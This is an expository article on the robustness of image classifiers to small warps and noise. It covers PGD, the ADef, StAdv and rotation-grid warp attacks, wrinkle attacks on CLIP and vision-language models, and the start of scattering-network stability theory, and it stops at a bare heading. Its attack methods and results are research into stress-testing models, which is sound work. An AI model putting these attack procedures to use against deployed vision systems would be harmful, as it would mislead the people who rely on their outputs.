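# Robustness to smooth deformations and group transformations: scattering networks, invariant kernels and what they guarantee

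## Two ways to call a change to an image small

An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "7". Deformation robustness means that the classifier returns the same label when someone shifts, rotates or gently bends the image. People hardly notice such changes, but neural networks often mislabel the changed images. Since about 2011, mathematicians have designed image representations that provably have some resistance to these changes. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, introduced the scattering transform, a cascade of filters with no trained parts. Alberto Bietti and Julien Mairal extended this analysis to kernels (similarity functions between images) that imitate convolutional networks, in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*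 (2017). Other researchers build exact symmetries, such as rotation, directly into the kernel.

Most work on robust classifiers deals with small amounts of noise that an attacker adds to the pixels, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from that work.

### Noise within a budget

An image is a list x of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. An adversarial example for x is an image x′ that looks the same as x to a person but gets a different label from the classifier.

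No program can check "looks the same to a person" directly. The usual substitute, as Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, describe it, is to write x′ = x + r and ask that the perturbation r have a small norm. Two norms do most of the work:

‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + … + rₙ²)  and  ‖r‖∞ = max |rⱼ|.

The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A norm-bounded perturbation is an r whose norm stays within a fixed limit ε. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm as the most common setting for CIFAR-10. Each colour value can then change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

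To find a harmful r, an attacker uses the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a network with weights θ does badly on an image x with true label y. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) ).

Each step moves every value by α in whichever direction raises the loss, and Π then projects the result back inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD is still part of the usual test, AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks that includes two PGD variants, according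 to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

The standard defence, adversarial training, uses the same search. It looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over training images, of

max L(θ, x + r, y)  subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε.

In practice, adversarial training runs PGD on each training image and updates the weights using the perturbed image. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 75.28% of test images under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.6% of unperturbed ones.

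All of this depends on the choice of the budget set. Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ ball as a stand-in for visual similarity and wrote that more comprehensive notions were an important direction for research. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) pointed out that images close enough in norm look alike, but that the converse does not always hold. For example, a slightly rotated image looks like the original but can be far from it in norm.

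### Moving the pixels

A warp changes where things are in a picture and leaves their brightness alone. Think of the image as a function x(u) that gives the brightness at each point u of the plane. A displacement field τ attaches a vector τ(u) to every point, and the warped image is

L_τ x(u) = x(u − τ(u)).

The value at u in the new picture comes from the point u − τ(u) in the old one. "Warp" and "deformation" mean the same thing here.

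Two numbers describe the size of a warp. The largest displacement, ‖τ‖∞, is the greatest length of any vector τ(u). The deformation size, ‖∇τ‖∞, is the largest norm of the matrix of spatial derivatives of τ, so it measures how much the displacement differs between neighbouring points. Mallat (2016) explains in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* that the change of coordinates multiplies the distance between two points by a factor between 1 − ‖∇τ‖∞ and 1 + ‖∇τ‖∞. When ‖∇τ‖∞ is below 1, no two points can move to the same place, and the warp is a diffeomorphism, which is a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. When it is above 1, the warp can fold the image over itself.

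Some values for a 32 × 32 image, with distances in pixels:

| Warp | Largest displacement ‖τ‖∞ | Deformation size ‖∇τ‖∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 1 pixel | 1 | 0 |
| Enlargement by about 5% around the centre | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Rotation by 10° around the centre | 3.9 | 0.17 |
| Back-and-forth ripple of 1 pixel, wavelength 16 pixels | 1 | 0.39 |
| Back-and-forth ripple of 1 pixel, wavelength 5 pixels | 1 | 1.26 |

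The shift and the two ripples move points equally far, yet the shift is harmless and the short ripple folds the image. A rotation stretches nothing, but its ∇τ is not zero. Strictly, ‖∇τ‖∞ measures departure from a shift, and "local stretching" is shorthand. A theorem that bounds damage by ‖∇τ‖∞ therefore guarantees that a shift does no damage, but it doesn't guarantee this for a rotation.

### A checkerboard and a little noise

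A checkerboard has squares one pixel wide, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and the pattern wraps around at the edges. Shifting it by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so ‖r‖∞ = 1, the largest change possible for pixel values between 0 and 1. The ℓ2 norm is also as large as possible, at √n, or about 55 for an image of CIFAR-10 size. Yet ∇τ = 0, nothing has moved by more than a pixel, and a person sees the same checkerboard.

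Shifting the image by two pixels produces zero change in either norm, although every point moves twice as far as in a one-pixel shift. Alaifari and colleagues note more generally that the size of τ is not a distance between images, since two fields of different sizes can produce the same image.

Photographs behave less extremely, but for the same reason. For a small displacement,

x(u − τ(u)) − x(u) ≈ −∇x(u) · τ(u),

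so the pixel change is large where brightness changes steeply, along edges, and vanishes in flat regions. Alaifari and colleagues illustrate this with a digit from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits. They shift it by two pixels one way and one the other, rotate it by 10°, and bend it along a smooth field. All three results are far from the original in the ℓ∞ norm, and the changes are minor to the eye.

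Adding or subtracting 8/255 at every value of the CIFAR-sized image produces a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, some 32 times smaller than for the shifted checkerboard. A warp generally can't reproduce this noise because it only rearranges brightness values already in the image. For example, a warp leaves a uniformly grey wall unchanged, while the noise adds speckle to it.

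Enlarging the ball to include the shifted checkerboard would require raising ε to 1. A ball of that size contains every possible image, so a classifier robust to all of them would have to return the same label for everything.

### Images near a manifold

The noisy picture and the shifted one differ in another way. Almost all lists of 3,072 numbers look like static, and natural pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of such lists. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural pictures lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, the data manifold. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) rightly warns that machine learning uses the word "manifold" loosely.

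Estimates of the dimension are low but inconsistent. Salvatore and colleagues measured roughly 10 or 20 effective dimensions for the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class, depending on the method. For MNIST images of the digit 1, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives a believed range of 8 to 11 dimensions out of 784, but the results of the eight estimators it compares range from 7.9 to 84.7. Images may also lie on many surfaces instead of one. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reviews evidence that images of different classes lie on separate surfaces of different dimensions.

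Pixel noise generally leaves this set. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give a reason that needs no experiment. In images of handwritten characters, certain background pixels always have the same value, so a perturbation that touches them produces a picture with zero probability under the data. (Their experiments also found ordinary adversarial examples leaving the manifold almost at right angles.)

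Small warps, by contrast, seem to stay close to the data, because similar changes occur naturally when someone writes a slightly wider 3 or a camera moves a little to the left. One well-known test set contains 698 images of a single sculpted face, and researchers generally put its dimension at three, two for the position of the camera and one for the lighting. Small changes of viewpoint act on the picture roughly as warps do. But this assumes that the data were collected with such variation, and a set of perfectly centred digits, for example, does not include shifted versions of them.

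Not everyone in this field relies on the manifold. Mallat assumes that the images fill an open region of the high-dimensional space and says explicitly that this region is not a low-dimensional manifold. His 2011 definition of stability covers all square-integrable functions on a bounded region, whether or not they are natural images.

The assumption that small warps are harmless fails in at least two ways, one of which comes from the pixel grid. The point u − τ(u) usually falls between pixels, so a program has to interpolate. Both Alaifari and colleagues and Engstrom and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. If the checkerboard is shifted sideways by half a pixel under this rule, each new value is the average of one black and one white pixel, and the board becomes a flat grey square, although ∇τ is still zero. A photograph loses only some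 fine detail, but the formula for L_τ does not include this blur. Rotation also exposes corners for which the original has no data. Engstrom and colleagues fill them with black, so a network that fails on such an image may be reacting partly to the corners.

A deformation can also change what an image means. Bruna and Mallat (2012) point out in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* that one can deform a one into a seven. Mallat notes that a deformation that preserves one digit can change the class of another, so the safe range varies between digits, and nobody knows it in advance. Stutz and colleagues accept a manipulated image as an adversarial example on the manifold only if the original label remains the most probable one under the true data distribution. That is the right requirement, but nobody knows this distribution for real photographs.

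Some natural changes fit neither description. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a street under snow. The snowy image is far from the clear one in any norm, and no warp turns one into the other.

### Symmetries compose, small warps do not

A shift by 3 pixels followed by a shift by 5 in the same direction is a shift by 8. Shifts form a group, meaning a set of transformations that contains the composition of any two members and the inverse of each. Rotations about a fixed point also form a group. The orbit of an image is the set of all images that the transformations in a group can produce from it.

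Let Φ be the representation, the features a system computes from an image before the final classifier. Φ is invariant to a group if Φ(g·x) = Φ(x) for every image x and every transformation g in the group. It is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way. Michael Bronstein and colleagues, in *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), illustrate both with convolutional networks. A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts, since its feature maps shift with the image, and a global average over those maps is invariant.

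The right group of transformations depends on the task. Flipping a tissue slide does not change the diagnosis, but mirroring a road sign may change its meaning. When the group suits the task, exact invariance is reasonable to require, because applying its transformations repeatedly always gives another transformation in the group.

Small warps lack this property. A picture enlarged by 1% seventy times doubles in size. Suppose Φ were exactly invariant to every warp with ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 0.01, for every image. Φ would then stay the same along any chain of such warps, however long, and one such chain turns a 1 into a 7. Exact invariance to small warps therefore forces invariance to the large warps they add up to, so Φ loses distinctions that the classifier needs.

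Invariance to shifts alone is too weak, though, because two numbers specify a shift and images within a class vary in many more ways. *Geometric Deep Learning* gives the example of a video in which several objects move in different directions, so no single shift turns one frame into the next. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) gives the example of a galaxy image mildly warped by gravitational lensing.

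The compromise is deformation stability. In the form that Bruna and Mallat use, it requires a constant C such that

‖Φ(L_τ x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · ‖x‖ · ‖∇τ‖∞

for every image and every small warp. Setting ∇τ = 0 makes the right-hand side zero, so the condition includes exact invariance to shifts. For other warps it lets the features drift in proportion to the deformation. Seventy small steps may then add up to a large change, as they should on the way from a one to a seven. Some versions add second derivatives of τ, or a small term in ‖τ‖∞ for representations that are only nearly invariant to shifts.

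Resistance to noise requires a separate inequality, so Mallat also asks that Φ be nonexpansive, ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖. For noise of 8/255 on a CIFAR-sized image, this limits the change in the features to about 1.7. For the shifted checkerboard, the limit is 55, which is too large to be useful, while the stability inequality gives a limit of zero.

### Kinds of evidence

Attack experiments and theorems support conclusions of different strength. An attack experiment searches for a warp that changes a network's label. Finding one proves that the label is not robust for that image, but after a failed search a better one might still succeed, so Salvatore and colleagues treat accuracy under attack as an upper bound on true robustness. Theorems about scattering and kernels cover all the images and warps that meet their conditions. However, they bound the movement of Φ, and the label is safe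 only if that movement is too small to close the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest.

Measurements on trained networks record how far the features move under sampled warps, but they provide little information about the worst warp. Attack tests of scattering and equivariant networks check whether the mathematical property leads to fewer errors against an adversary. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the label of a given image, and it doesn't cover other images or perturbations outside that set.

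## Attack experiments: searching for a warp that changes the label

The gradient that PGD uses to find harmful noise can also guide a search for harmful warps, because a program can compute how each pixel value changes with the displacement field. In the best-known experiments, from 2017 to 2019, the search succeeded for almost every image on networks with ordinary training.

### ADef, one step at a time

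Alaifari and colleagues built their algorithm, ADef, by adapting DeepFool, an earlier noise attack, to displacement fields. Let l be the correct label of an image x, k some wrong label, and F_l and F_k the scores of the two. The difference

f(x) = F_k(x) − F_l(x)

is negative as long as the correct label scores higher. The attack looks for a small field τ that raises this difference to zero.

ADef begins by approximating f as a linear function of τ. The effect of a tiny movement at point u depends on how steeply the brightness varies there and on how strongly the score difference responds to that pixel. Multiplying the two gives a vector at each pixel,

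D(u) = ∂f/∂x(u) · ∇x(u),

and for small fields

f(warped x) ≈ f(x) + Σ D(u) · τ(u),

where the sum runs over all pixels. (Alaifari and colleagues write the warped image as x(u + τ(u)), so their arrows point the opposite way from those of L_τ. The sizes are the same.)

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives a single equation. A 28 × 28 image has 1,568 unknowns, two for each pixel, so infinitely many fields solve it. ADef takes the least-squares solution, which has the smallest sum of squared displacements:

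τ(u) = −f(x) · D(u) / Σ |D(v)|².

Suppose f(x) = −5 and D is zero except at two pixels, where it points to the right with lengths 3 and 1. ADef then moves those two pixels by 1.5 and 0.5, since 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 5, and does not move the others.

The displacement gathers at edges because ∇x is zero in flat regions, so the formula gives D = 0 and τ = 0 there.

A field that jumps from pixel to pixel would look ragged, so ADef smooths it with a Gaussian blur S. The smoothed field is

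τ = −f(x) · S(SD) / Σ |SD(v)|².

It still solves the equation exactly, because a Gaussian blur is symmetric and Σ D · S(SD) therefore equals Σ |SD|².

ADef then warps the image. Because the linear approximation holds only near τ = 0, one warp is often not enough, so the algorithm repeats the calculation on the warped image until the label changes. If the image lands on the boundary between two labels, ADef enlarges the total field by 10% or 20% to move the image across it. When there are several candidate wrong labels, ADef computes a field for each and applies the one whose largest displacement is smallest.

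Alaifari and colleagues attacked two small convolutional networks for MNIST and two large ones for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the label without moving any pixel more than 3 pixels in total. The success rates below are shares of the images that each network originally classified correctly, and the averages cover only successful attacks.

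| Network | Accuracy | ADef success | Average largest displacement (pixels) | Average ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 98.99% | 99.85% | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| MNIST-B | 98.91% | 99.51% | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 77.56% | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 76.97% | 99.78% | 0.56 | 0.19 |

On ImageNet, moving pixels by about half a pixel in an image more than 200 pixels wide was enough to change the label. But the largest change in pixel value averaged 0.19 or 0.20, around 25 times the noise budget of 2/255 that was common for ImageNet at the time, so a test limited to that budget would not include these images.

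The table gives displacements, but the theorems on deformation stability depend on ‖∇τ‖∞, which Alaifari and colleagues do not report. Their Inception-v3 experiment with wider blurs gives some indirect evidence, because a wide Gaussian makes neighbouring pixels move together. The attack's success rate fell from 98.94% with a standard deviation of 1 pixel to 86.66% with 4 pixels and 67.54% with 8. Smoother warps that change the label are therefore harder to find, but even the smoothest setting fooled the network on about two thirds of the images. The true share may be higher, because a very smooth field can exceed the 3-pixel limit without visibly damaging the image.

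The MNIST results need more caution because a pixel is a larger part of a 28-pixel-wide image. Alaifari and colleagues point out that some of their warped digits have begun to resemble the wrong class. In one, the top of a 4 curves over slightly, as in a 9, so a network that changes its answer there is not entirely wrong.

### Training against noise, training against warps

Alaifari and colleagues also used ADef for adversarial training. They trained one copy of each MNIST network on PGD noise of up to 0.3 and another on ADef warps, then attacked all four copies.

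| Network | Trained against | PGD success | ADef success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | PGD | 5.81% | 6.67% |
| MNIST-A | ADef | 100% | 54.16% |
| MNIST-B | PGD | 5.84% | 20.35% |
| MNIST-B | ADef | 100% | 45.07% |

Training on noise protected networks from warps better than training on warps did, but this result is too little evidence for a general conclusion. MNIST images are nearly black and white, so a network can resist noise of 0.3 by in effect rounding each value to 0 or 1. Rounding would also undo many warps of less than half a pixel, which mostly turn black and white edge pixels grey. This may explain the result, and if it does, the protection would not carry over to photographs. Alaifari and colleagues say that the result needs similar tests on ImageNet to be conclusive.

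A second warp attack from the same year gives a less comfortable picture of the PGD-trained networks. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, searched for a field that minimises

(attack loss) + 0.05 · (sum of differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels).

The second term is zero for a pure shift and grows as neighbouring pixels move apart. This makes it closer to the deformation size ‖∇τ‖∞ than ADef's 3-pixel limit is, although it sums the differences between neighbours, while ‖∇τ‖∞ takes the largest. The attack, usually called StAdv, produced the wrong label the researchers had chosen in at least 98.8% of cases on three MNIST and two CIFAR-10 networks. Here too the displacement was largest near edges. In a study, 93 participants saw an original photograph and its warped version side by side for two seconds. They picked the warped one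 as more realistic 47% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. They judged realism and did not name the object.

StAdv succeeded in 28% to 50% of cases against PGD-trained MNIST networks, while two standard noise attacks succeeded in at most 9%. On the two PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks, StAdv succeeded in 49% and 32% of cases. Much of the gap between StAdv's MNIST rates and ADef's 7% and 20% may come from the networks rather than the attacks, because the two papers mostly tested different MNIST networks. On the one architecture they share, MNIST-B, ADef succeeded in 20% of cases and StAdv in 28%. StAdv also has no fixed limit on displacement, which makes the rates harder to compare.

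In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues ran something close to the missing ImageNet test, using 100 of the dataset's classes. Their attack starts from a random warp and improves it by gradient search, with Gaussian smoothing of 3 pixels. Training against the larger warps generally raised accuracy against large warps but lowered it against every other attack in the study. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) measures this with a score where 100 means roughly as accurate as a network trained against that same attack. A network trained on large warps scored 91 against warps and 31 against ℓ∞ noise. A network trained on both attacks, with smaller warps, scored 63 against warps and 68 against ℓ∞ noise.

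So ADef's odd ranking of the two kinds of training did not reappear on photographs. Its other finding, that networks trained on warps remain open to noise, did. (There are theorems on such a trade-off for simplified settings.)

### Rotations and shifts

ADef and StAdv choose a separate displacement for every pixel. Engstrom and colleagues tested an attacker who chooses only three numbers, which are a rotation angle of up to 30° and horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. The shift limit is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. A 30° rotation has a deformation size of about 0.52.

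They compared several ways of choosing the three numbers. The gradient search takes 200 steps of projected gradient ascent on the loss. "Worst of 10" draws ten random combinations and keeps the most harmful. The grid search tries 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, for a total of 775 combinations per image. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network still classified correctly.

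| Training and test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Ordinary training, one random combination | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Ordinary training, gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Ordinary training, worst of 10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Ordinary training, grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Ordinary training, grid of shifts only | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
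| Random rotations and shifts in training, grid search | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| Training on the worst of 10, grid search | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| Training on the worst of 10 plus voting, grid search | 97.0 | 77.3 | 56.5 |
| Training on ℓ∞ noise, grid search | 1.2 | 6.0 | – |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random draw. Mądry and colleagues had found the opposite for noise, where PGD runs from many starting points ended at almost the same loss.

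Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss as a function of angle and shift to see why. The surface has many separate peaks, most of them low, and on MNIST it also has wide flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there. For a given photograph, angles that fool the network can alternate with angles that don't. With only three numbers to adjust, the search has few ways around a low peak. Having so few parameters also makes the grid search practical, at 775 evaluations per image. An equivalent search over noise, trying just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, would take 2^3072 evaluations.

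The black corners that rotation exposes do not explain the losses. Engstrom and colleagues retrained the networks on images with black borders, wide enough that no part of the picture left the frame, and repeated the test on bordered images. Grid search still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images nearly solved the problem on MNIST and helped a great deal on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised accuracy against the grid search by less than two points and lowered accuracy on the original images by ten. Training on the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift worked much better. This is a rough version of adversarial training that uses random draws instead of gradient search, which fails here, and it makes training about six times slower. On photographs, voting helps further. The program classifies several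 randomly rotated and shifted copies of the image and returns the most common label. Even with these defenses, the best ImageNet network lost about a quarter of its accuracy under the grid search.

Training on ℓ∞ noise raised accuracy under grid search only from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10, and lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST. Anyone relying on the gradient search would have missed the harm on MNIST, because under that search the noise-trained network scored 81.2%, slightly above the ordinary network's 79.8%.

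This casts doubt on ADef's low success against PGD-trained MNIST networks, because ADef also follows gradients. ADef may not fail in the same way, since adjusting 1,568 numbers instead of three may give it more ways past a low peak. But nobody can check this with a grid search over that many numbers. Kang and colleagues gave their own warp search 100 steps, compared with 50 for their noise attacks, and still write that they are not confident it fully solves the problem.

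### Work since 2024

Small shifts still affect networks newer than those discussed so far, which all date from 2019 or earlier, even though the newer ones are much larger and train on far more images. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight turn of the camera that moves the picture by one pixel. This significantly changed the representations of about 40% of test images in leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Networks built to be robust to cyclic shifts, in which pixels leaving on one side re-enter on the other, did better, but a realistic one-pixel shift could still fool them 11% of the time. Their design does not cover the new content that enters at the edge when a real camera turns.

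Many recent tests use vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (*Same Answer, Different Representations*, 2026) gave such models multiple-choice questions about pictures, then shifted each picture sideways by 4 to 16 pixels with wrap-around, or rotated it by 30° either way. For Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, 6.2% of the shifts changed the answer, and 16.8% of pictures had at least one such change among the eight shifts tried. Rotations changed the answer 12.2% of the time.

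Larger models were no steadier. Gemma-3-12B answered more questions correctly than Gemma-3-4B, yet 35.5% of pictures had a harmful shift for the larger model and 22.9% for the smaller one. Most of this would not show up in an accuracy figure. In one run of about 28,000 shifted pictures, Qwen3-VL-2B went from right to wrong 694 times and from wrong to right 618 times, so the changes nearly cancelled. Rotation can change the correct answer to a question about which object is left of another, so part of its effect is legitimate. Wani and colleagues tried a short fixed list of changes and did not search for the worst one, so an attacker could presumably cause more errors.

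In *When Surfaces Lie* (March 2026), Hu, Sun and colleagues searched for harmful warps that imitate creases in paper or cloth. Their program adds up ripples at three scales to form an imaginary surface and moves each pixel in proportion to the surface's slope there. It also brightens or darkens the image to match the creases. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most harmful settings, tries up to 350 versions of each image. The search needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

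The first targets were four CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a text and can classify the image by comparing it with each class name.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on wrinkled images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 43% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 58% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 66% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 42% |

Hu and colleagues then gave the same wrinkled images to vision-language models, without adjusting the attack. The share of questions about the images answered correctly fell from 68% to 45% for LLaVA-1.5, from 45% to 14% for OpenFlamingo, from 63% to 32% for one version of BLIP-2 and from 68% to 41% for InstructBLIP. Captions also got worse. One model added a parked car to its caption for a picture of a fighter jet on a runway.

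These numbers overstate what warping alone can do, because the wrinkled images also change in brightness. That change can be large. The settings allow parts of an image to drop to 40% of their original brightness, whereas moving pixels around cannot darken a uniformly white area. The experiments compare different scales of wrinkle but never separate the effect of the warp from that of the shading. GPT-4o also rated the wrinkled images as less natural than the originals, with scores of 2.3 to 2.7 against 3.65. The test set has only 300 photographs, and most of the models date from 2023.

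There is less evidence on stronger models. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models two images and asked whether the second was a rotated copy of the first. With rotations of 90°, 180° and 270°, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time for photographs and 92.3% for sketches. For handwritten characters from 50 scripts, rotated by 10° to 90°, its accuracy was 75.6%, where guessing gives 50%. This test has no attacker, and recognising a rotation is a different task from keeping the same label under one. Still, the results suggest that good performance on photographs depends partly on familiar content.

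Researchers still use warp attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, used StAdv as an example of an attack the defender did not expect. Networks trained against ℓ2 noise did poorly against it, and further training on StAdv alone made them less resistant to noise. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) applies warps to target recognition in radar images. It moves a small set of control points and fills in a smooth field between them, so it searches over far fewer numbers than if it used one displacement per pixel.

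### When the search finds nothing

A warp that makthe network misclassify an image proves that the network is not robust on that image, even if the search that found it was crude. Trying ten random warps per image was enough to lower the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.6% to 20.1%.

A defence can seem to work only because the search for a warp did not take it into account. Xiao and colleagues tested a simple defence that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. It restored the correct label for 45% to 80% of the images they had warped without accounting for the averaging. When they treated the averaging as the first layer of the network and ran the attack again, it succeeded nearly every time.

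Even the grid search can miss a harmful warp. Its angles are 2° apart, and on CIFAR-10 its shifts are 1.5 pixels apart, so a network that gives the right label at 6° and 8° may still fail at 7°. A finer grid leaves smaller gaps, but it still leaves gaps. Ruling out a failure between grid points requires a bound on how fast the network's scores can change as the image moves. For free-form warps, no grid is feasible, so any guarantee must rest on the bound alone. The scattering transform was designed so that its features satisfy a bound of this kind.

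## The stability theorem for scattering networks

A representation that maps every image to zero is unaffected by warps but keeps no information about the image. Averaging an image over wide windows comes close to this extreme. Getter and Trapasso (2026), in *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering*, note that a smooth warp changes averages over windows of width s by at most a constant times ‖x‖ · ‖τ‖∞/s. Wide windows therefore give stable features, but they also remove edges and texture, which often distinguish one object from another. It is hard to keep this fine detail, the high frequencies of the image, in a form that small warps barely change.

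### The Fourier modulus

The Fourier transform describes an image x as a sum of waves. The modulus (size) of the complex number x̂(ω) gives the strength of the wave with frequency ω, and its phase (angle) gives the wave's position. Shifting the image by c multiplies x̂(ω) by e^(−ic·ω), which changes the phase but not the modulus. The Fourier modulus |x̂(ω)| is therefore exactly invariant to shifts at all frequencies, including high ones.

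It is not stable to warps, though. Mallat demonstrates this with a wave packet on a line,

x(u) = e^(iξu) θ(u),

where a smooth envelope θ confines a wave of frequency ξ to a short stretch. The packet's Fourier modulus is a single bump centred on ξ. The width of the bump, the bandwidth, depends only on θ. The warp τ(u) = su turns x(u) into x((1 − s)u), which moves the centre of the bump to (1 − s)ξ.

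If a packet has frequency 1000 and bandwidth 1, a 1% rescaling moves its spectral bump from 1000 to 990. That is ten bandwidths, so the old and new spectra hardly overlap. Two functions of equal norm that do not overlap are √2 times that norm apart, so a 1% warp changes the Fourier modulus as much as swapping the packet for an unrelated one would. Deformation stability would need a constant C of at least √2/0.01, or about 141. At a frequency of 1,000,000, a rescaling of 0.001% also moves the bump by ten bandwidths, and C would have to be at least 141,000. Since frequencies have no upper limit, no constant works for every signal.

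It does not help to align the images first by finding an anchor point in each, such as the place where some filter responds most strongly, and moving it to the origin. Bruna and Mallat prove that the distance between two images aligned this way is at least 1/(2π) times the distance between their Fourier moduli, so alignment fails on the same packets. They also point out that very different signals can have the same Fourier modulus. For example, a single spike and the sweep e^(iu²), whose frequency rises steadily, have the same constant modulus.

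### Bands as wide as their frequency

The Fourier modulus separates frequencies equally finely everywhere, while a rescaling moves a frequency ξ by sξ, which grows with ξ. Frequency bands that widen in proportion to their centre avoid this mismatch, and wavelets have such bands. Bruna and Mallat use the Morlet wavelet,

ψ(u) = C₁ (e^(iu·ξ) − C₂) e^(−|u|²/(2σ²)).

This is a wave under a Gaussian envelope, and the choice of C₂ makes ψ integrate to zero. All the other filters are copies of ψ that are 2^j times narrower and turned by a rotation r:

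ψ_λ(u) = 2^(2j) ψ(2^j r⁻¹u),  where λ = 2^j r.

Doubling a wavelet's center frequency halves its width in space and doubles the width of its frequency band. Near a frequency of 1,000, the band might run from 700 to 1,400. A packet that moves from 1,000 to 990 stays well inside that band, so the wavelet's response hardly changes. The same holds for a 1% rescaling at a frequency of a million.

Filtering means taking the convolution

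x ⋆ ψ_λ(u) = ∫ x(v) ψ_λ(u − v) dv,

which measures how strongly the image oscillates around the point u at one scale and in one direction. Wavelets cover the frequencies above about 2^(−J), and a smooth averaging window φ_J, about 2^J wide, covers the rest. Mallat chooses the filters so that together they preserve the norm:

‖x ⋆ φ_J‖² + Σ ‖x ⋆ ψ_λ‖² = ‖x‖²,

with the sum over all scales and directions. W_J x stands for the whole collection of filtered images.

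### Why the modulus

Filtering is equivariant to shifts, not invariant. Averaging x ⋆ ψ_λ over all positions gives a shift-invariant quantity, but it is zero for every image because ψ integrates to zero. In fact, any shift-invariant quantity that depends linearly on x ⋆ ψ_λ is zero. Getting a nonzero invariant therefore requires a nonlinear operation M between the filter and the average.

Mallat first considers an M that cancels the oscillation by multiplying by a wave of the opposite frequency, after a correction for phase. The average is no longer zero, but it equals a constant times the Fourier modulus at the centre of the band, so the instability returns. This happens because the multiplying wave has a fixed frequency and does not stretch with the image.

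M should therefore commute with warps, M L_τ = L_τ M, so that warping before M gives the same result as warping after it. This all but forces M to act on each value separately. Take a warp that leaves one point u where it is and moves the points around it. If M commutes with this warp, the output of M at u stays the same although the surroundings of u have changed, so that output cannot depend on the surroundings. (The full proof needs a mild differentiability condition.)

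Mallat also wants M to be nonexpansive and to preserve the magnitude of each value. The identity meets all these conditions but leaves the average at zero. Among the remaining candidates, Mallat picks the modulus |x ⋆ ψ_λ|, which removes the phase and gives the smoothest result.

The modulus turns fast oscillations into slow ones. Suppose x(u) = cos(1000u) + a·cos(1010u), and both waves fall within one wavelet band. The modulus of the filtered signal then has a nonzero average and oscillates at frequency 10, the difference between the two frequencies, like the slow beat of two slightly mistuned strings.

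### The cascade

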